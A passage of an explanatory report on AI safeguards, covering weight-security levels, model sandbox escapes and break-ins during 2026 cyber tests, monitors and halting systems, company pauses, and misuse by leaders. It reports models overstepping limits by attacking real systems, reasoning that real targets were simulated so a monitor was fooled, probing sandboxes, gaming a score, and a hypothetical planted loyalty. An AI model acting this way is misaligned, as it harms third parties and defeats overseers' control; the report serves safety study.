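| ProteinMPNN, which finds protein sequences to fit a given shape | Opus 5 beat the original's score, and Kimi K3's best attempt reached 98% of it | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures | No clear success | $31.24 |

The scores somewhat overstate what the agents achieved. The agents could focus on one measure, whereas the original developers wanted a generally useful tool. For the private tool, the measure only checked whether the molecules were chemically valid, so nearly every attempt scored close to the maximum. On RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores by returning known protein structures without building a working tool.

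Some agents may also have memorized the originals during training. A model that reviewed the transcripts found signs of this in 24 of the 72 attempts. Of those 24, 17 involved ProteinMPNN, which has been public since 2022, and only three involved the private tool, so memorization probably explains less of the result for that tool.

That result is the most relevant to managed access, because the tool's developer had actually withheld the code. Access to the full paper also made little difference. With only the abstract, the agents did just as well on the private tool, and their average score on ProteinMPNN fell from 92% of the original's to 85%. Publishing less would therefore do little to protect simple tools. Complex ones still seem hard to rebuild, but the failures may partly reflect the time limit, since the original RFdiffusion3 training code also produced nothing usable in 12 hours on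 the same hardware.

Fable's refusal didn't limit what an outsider could build, since Opus 5 and Kimi K3 did not refuse the work. But every agent in the experiment started with the training data, which a real outsider might not have. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models also depended on data, because training on some families of viruses didn't make them good at others. Both groups suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data. For proteins, this could mainly protect data not yet published.

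## Weight security, alignment and limits on internal use compared with API safeguards

Open-weight models gain a new ability months after a leading company offers it to customers. Someone who steals the company's weights doesn't have to wait, and may get the ability before customers do, because companies test their models internally before release. The stolen copy also has none of the API safeguards.

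Checks on customers' requests also do little to reduce the risks from a model that misbehaves inside the company or from the people who run the company. These risks need other controls, most of which are less mature than API safeguards.

### Five levels of weight security

In 2024, the research organisation RAND proposed a scale of five security levels (SL) for protecting model weights. Each level describes the strongest attackers that a company should usually be able to stop:

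| Level | Attackers the company should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states' cyber units in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same units in their top-priority operations |

In August 2025, AI Lab Watch compared the claims of the four companies that had begun to rely on biological safeguards:

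| Company | Claim about its weights | AI Lab Watch's view |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies | Adequate for the models of the time, if true |
| OpenAI | Had "sufficiently minimized" the risk | Probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Had reached SL2 | Credible, but inadequate |
| xAI | Secure against motivated attackers without a state behind them | Very implausible |

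AI Lab Watch thought these models needed SL3, because criminals who stole the weights might publish them. Only Anthropic and xAI claimed roughly that kind of protection, and Anthropic's claim had a large exception, since its security standard didn't require protection against insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic added this exception just before it had to meet the standard. AI Lab Watch presumed it did so because it couldn't meet the old version.

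The exception matters even if every employee is honest, because an outsider who hacks an employee's account can act as that employee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people have such access, and that a criminal group has a 1% chance each year of taking over any one person's account. The group has a 95% chance of taking over at least one account that year. If only 30 people have access, the chance falls to 26%. A hijacked account doesn't guarantee a theft, since the group would still have to move a huge file out of the company unnoticed. But a company that leaves these people out of its standard can't use the standard to show that criminals will fail.

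### Why theft by a state is worse

A state can spend years on one target, bribe or threaten employees and tamper with equipment before it arrives. If it steals the weights, API safeguards, however good, don't limit what it can do with the model.

A state that steals a model's weights may also lose control of its copy. AI Lab Watch points out that a sophisticated thief could sell the weights, publish them or store them so carelessly that others steal them, and that companies avoid discussing this. So if a company protects its weights from terrorists but not from states, terrorists may still get them.

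The sooner a model's weights are stolen and published, the less protection its API safeguards provide. Suppose safeguards would keep an ability from attackers for six months, until open models catch up. If the chance of someone stealing and publishing the weights is 5% each month, the safeguards give about five months of protection on average. If the monthly chance is 20%, they give about three. A state that steals the weights and keeps them to itself doesn't give other attackers the ability any sooner, but it gains an unguarded model for its own weapons programmes and hackers.

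AI Lab Watch wants SL5 mainly because of future models that greatly accelerate AI research. If a rival can steal such a model immediately, the developer can't slow down much to work on safety without the rival overtaking it. Some of the same security measures would make it harder to tamper with training data or secretly train a model to serve a particular person.

Of the four companies, only Anthropic said in 2025 that it wanted to protect weights against states, which it planned to do by the time AI could dramatically speed up AI progress. Google DeepMind planned to go no higher than SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. OpenAI intended to write a higher standard later, and xAI said nothing about future security. According to AI Lab Watch, none of the four was on track.

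It also argued that even a company focused on safety shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, because the cost would let less careful companies pull ahead. Such a company should instead be clearly more secure than its rivals, say openly that its security is still bad, and try to get the others to improve together. This advice is realistic, but following it would leave weights exposed to theft by states as long as the companies failed to agree.

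By late 2026, Amodei had said that Anthropic's next models would require a higher standard of security and alignment "than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had also acknowledged that a determined and highly capable state might get Mythos 5 without its safeguards. These statements are more candid than most of the claims of 2025, but outsiders can't tell from them which attackers the company can now stop.

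### Models that broke into real systems

In the most serious incidents of 2026, the models themselves carried out the break-ins, so even perfect security against theft wouldn't have prevented them. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents escaped and hundreds of them took part in the attack.

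OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. California sued the company in November over at least 80 escapes, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found three break-ins, which it disclosed on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

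All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside company, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but not which systems were off limits. A configuration error had left internet access open. Anthropic had deliberately switched off its cyber safeguards, as is standard in tests of hacking ability.

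| Model | What it did | How it described the target in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine and collected passwords | Part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | A real company, but part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | A copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
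| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used a leaked password to enter a security company's database | A simulation |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it couldn't complete the task. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it explored its surroundings and found a way onto the internet. A working command might have prevented this incident.

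Anthropic first said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models misread or ignored evidence in ways that let them continue (biased reasoning) and were willing to cause harm to finish a task (recklessness).

To test this, researchers reran the models from points in the original records, with small changes to the evidence. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified reruns. Adding a record that showed an established business barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions were harmless reading. A forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. So Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, and it stopped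 because it was told that it had no permission.

Mythos 5 was more worrying. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it mention possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model stopped by itself in the original test but carried on in most reruns, so Anthropic may have been lucky that it stopped the first time.

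### The British test and its replay

Two days before Anthropic's disclosure, AISI discovered a similar problem in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), cyber safeguards were again off on purpose, but this time the testers had also deliberately given the models internet access. A configuration error therefore can't explain what happened.

AISI's report, quoted by Willison, covers 122 attempts at two cyber challenges between July 25 and 28. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 attempts. Of the 19 actions AISI counted, Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

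In one of them, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, and the developer rejected it. AISI knows of no resulting harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls to its tests. AISI also said that its test conditions don't reflect commercial use. That is true for most customers, but vetted organisations also use Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers that protect Fable 5.

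AISI later replayed the scenario and published the results in October. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked the model about the attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. The model could recognise the harm and still attack, so a written test of its values might not reveal the problem.

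Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their outputs also described the scenario as a test more often, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation they took to be real.

### What a misuse classifier can catch

Anthropic checked whether the safeguards on its public models would have stopped its three main incidents. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, presumably because the models were doing much the same things a human hacker would do.

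Other monitors did less well. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding tool would have stopped two of the three incidents. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. This is a serious weakness, because the same biased reasoning that led the model to attack also misled the monitor.

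A classifier can greatly reduce harm where it is running. Suppose a company's models perform a million tasks a day, and one in 10,000 creates conditions like those in the tests. If the models act harmfully in 82% of those cases, they commit 82 harmful acts a day. Better training that cuts the rate to 31% would reduce that to 31 a day. A classifier that catches 99% of harmful acts would leave less than one a day, even without the better training. The one-in-10,000 and 99% figures are invented, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in ordinary work.

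But companies switch these classifiers off for the kind of testing in which the incidents happened, and for some of their most trusted customers. The classifiers also cover only certain kinds of harm. When Anthropic simulated ordinary software work with tasks that couldn't be completed inside the sandbox, Mythos 5 probed the sandbox's boundary 60% of the time. In a business simulation, Fable 5 once rationalised joining a price-fixing scheme, which a filter for cyberattacks isn't designed to detect.

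A classifier also does not change the model's tendencies. If the classifier blocks one reckless method, the model can try another, and it will still do harm to finish a task whenever the classifier is off or fails to detect the harm.

Anthropic has looked for the cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one. It appeared during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but did not become more common as that stage went on. Adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour made it rarer, which may explain why newer models do better.

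In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also believed, correctly, that the environment was fake. Still, Anthropic's pre-release tests of Mythos 5 had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. Developers are better at testing whether a classifier blocks known attacks than at finding a harmful tendency they haven't thought to look for.

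### OpenAI's two pauses

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that the company had also put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools.

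This monitoring works much like the newest API classifiers. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the work.

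The new measures failed their first known test. On September 20, a model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI conceded that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet.

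Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half hours more. Detecting the breach quickly was of limited use without a reliable way to stop the model. The harm seems to have been slight, but a model with the same access and a more dangerous task could have done a lot of harm in that time.

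OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It has since moved this training offline and used its own models to attack the barriers around it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, among other flaws. The exercise is meant to find such flaws before a model in training does, but the findings also show how hard it is to contain models this good at hacking. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI doesn't claim the new environments are impossible to breach.

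According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company also built a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself breaks down. If monitoring again took 15 minutes and the automatic pause worked, a breach like September's would last about 16 minutes instead of 165. If staff had to decide and took their full 30 minutes, it would last about 46 minutes.

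A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Internal use remains risky because employees can give a model access to the internet and company systems. OpenAI tested its monitoring for this stage by recreating a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. OpenAI chose the situations from past failures, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour.

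OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as something OpenAI is working towards. The importance of the quality of these documents became clear in September, when an argument that had seemed good enough to continue training turned out to rest on one false assumption about network access.

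### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its next model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. This distinguishes the delay from OpenAI's pauses, which began after models had escaped, and from Anthropic's separate pause in releases while it improved its misuse classifiers.

Johnson also reports that Anthropic restricted employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, and that it will experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses frontier models to help train others. The wait would give staff time to notice misbehaviour before a model can affect its successors. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR, access to its models similar to what employees have, so the company is no longer the only judge of its own internal use.

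The delay puts a company at a disadvantage when its American rivals are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind, and it may do little to slow AI overall. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The group's wider objection, set out in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), is that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

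Anthropic mainly wanted time to fix particular weaknesses. If it uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, every later model will be better protected, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later than they would have. The delay should therefore be judged by the state of Anthropic's security and alignment in January, rather than by how long it postpones danger. Amodei has said the delay could last longer if progress is unsatisfactory.

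### When the people in charge are the threat

A company's leaders decide which safeguards run and who may use the model without them. They can exempt an account from the classifiers, order staff to remove refusal training, or use a research version that never had it. Weight security doesn't stop leaders from misusing a model either, because they don't need to steal one they are authorised to use.

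Anthropic accidentally left its biological classifiers turned off on its human feedback platforms for 11 months. Someone in charge could deliberately turn the classifiers off for a much smaller group of people.

A government can pressure a company from outside, as the US government did in June 2026 when it got Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours of a formal order. A government that can force a company to withdraw a model might also be able to take over the company's computers or force it to supply a model without safeguards. Moving abroad would only put the company under another government. Limits on this kind of misuse therefore have to come mainly from courts, legislatures and the officials who would carry out the orders.

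Firm refusals in the model could still hinder a leader if the company restricts access to versions without them. The company can require several people to approve each request for such a version, and it can keep a record that the leader can't delete. If the leader needs ten employees to cooperate, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing or raising the alarm, the chance that at least one does so is 89%, compared with 20% if the leader needs only one employee.

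This is a good reason to want both robust refusals and strict control over unrestricted versions, since neither does much alone. But a leader would choose loyal employees, which lowers the real chance of an alarm. As models do more of a company's work, the leader also needs fewer people. And someone who controls training could give the model a hidden loyalty, so that it would refuse to help anyone except the leader with a coup.

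The 2026 incidents are another reason for caution. Opus 4.7 stopped attacking when it read an operator's note that access was prohibited. A leader can instead give the model real authorisation, or pretend the whole operation is an exercise.

Openness may help more, because a small conspiracy is harder to carry out if more people know what a company's models can do and who is using them. The outside evaluators working inside Anthropic are a modest step toward this openness. However, leaders who invite evaluators in can usually send them away, unless the law gives the evaluators a right to stay.

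### The controls compared

API safeguards have the best evidence behind them, partly because outsiders can attack a public product and report how long the attack took. They would need a company's permission to test its weight security or internal rules in the same way.

| Control | Threat it addresses | Evidence that it works | Cost | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API safeguards | Misuse by customers, and some harmful acts by models | Thousands of hours of red teaming, though skilled testers still get through | Little computing with the newest designs, but blocked legitimate work | The provider can fix the hole or withdraw the model within hours, but can't take back answers |
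| Weight security | Theft by criminals, rivals and states | Mostly companies' own claims, and no confirmed public theft as of December 2025 | High at SL5, enough for a company acting alone to fall behind | Irreversible, because the thief keeps a copy |
| Alignment training and testing | Harmful behaviour by the model, wherever it runs | Severe harm in about a third of simulated runs for two newer Claude models, down from 82% for Mythos 5 | Research staff and computing | The developer can retrain a model it still controls, but can't undo the harm |
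| Isolation, monitoring and halting | Harm from models in training, testing and internal use | Isolation failed in July and September, and monitoring caught the September escape within 15 minutes | For monitoring, about 20% of the computing it covers | Staff can stop the model unless it has copied itself elsewhere |
| Pauses and delays | Weak security or alignment in the next model | OpenAI's August fixes didn't prevent the September escape, and Anthropic's results are due in January | Weeks of progress, while rivals continue | The company can pause again, if the danger hasn't already spread |
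| Limits on those in charge | Seizures of power and other abuse by leaders or governments | Almost none specific to AI | Slower decisions and less freedom for leaders | Very hard to reverse, because people who seize power can remove the limits |
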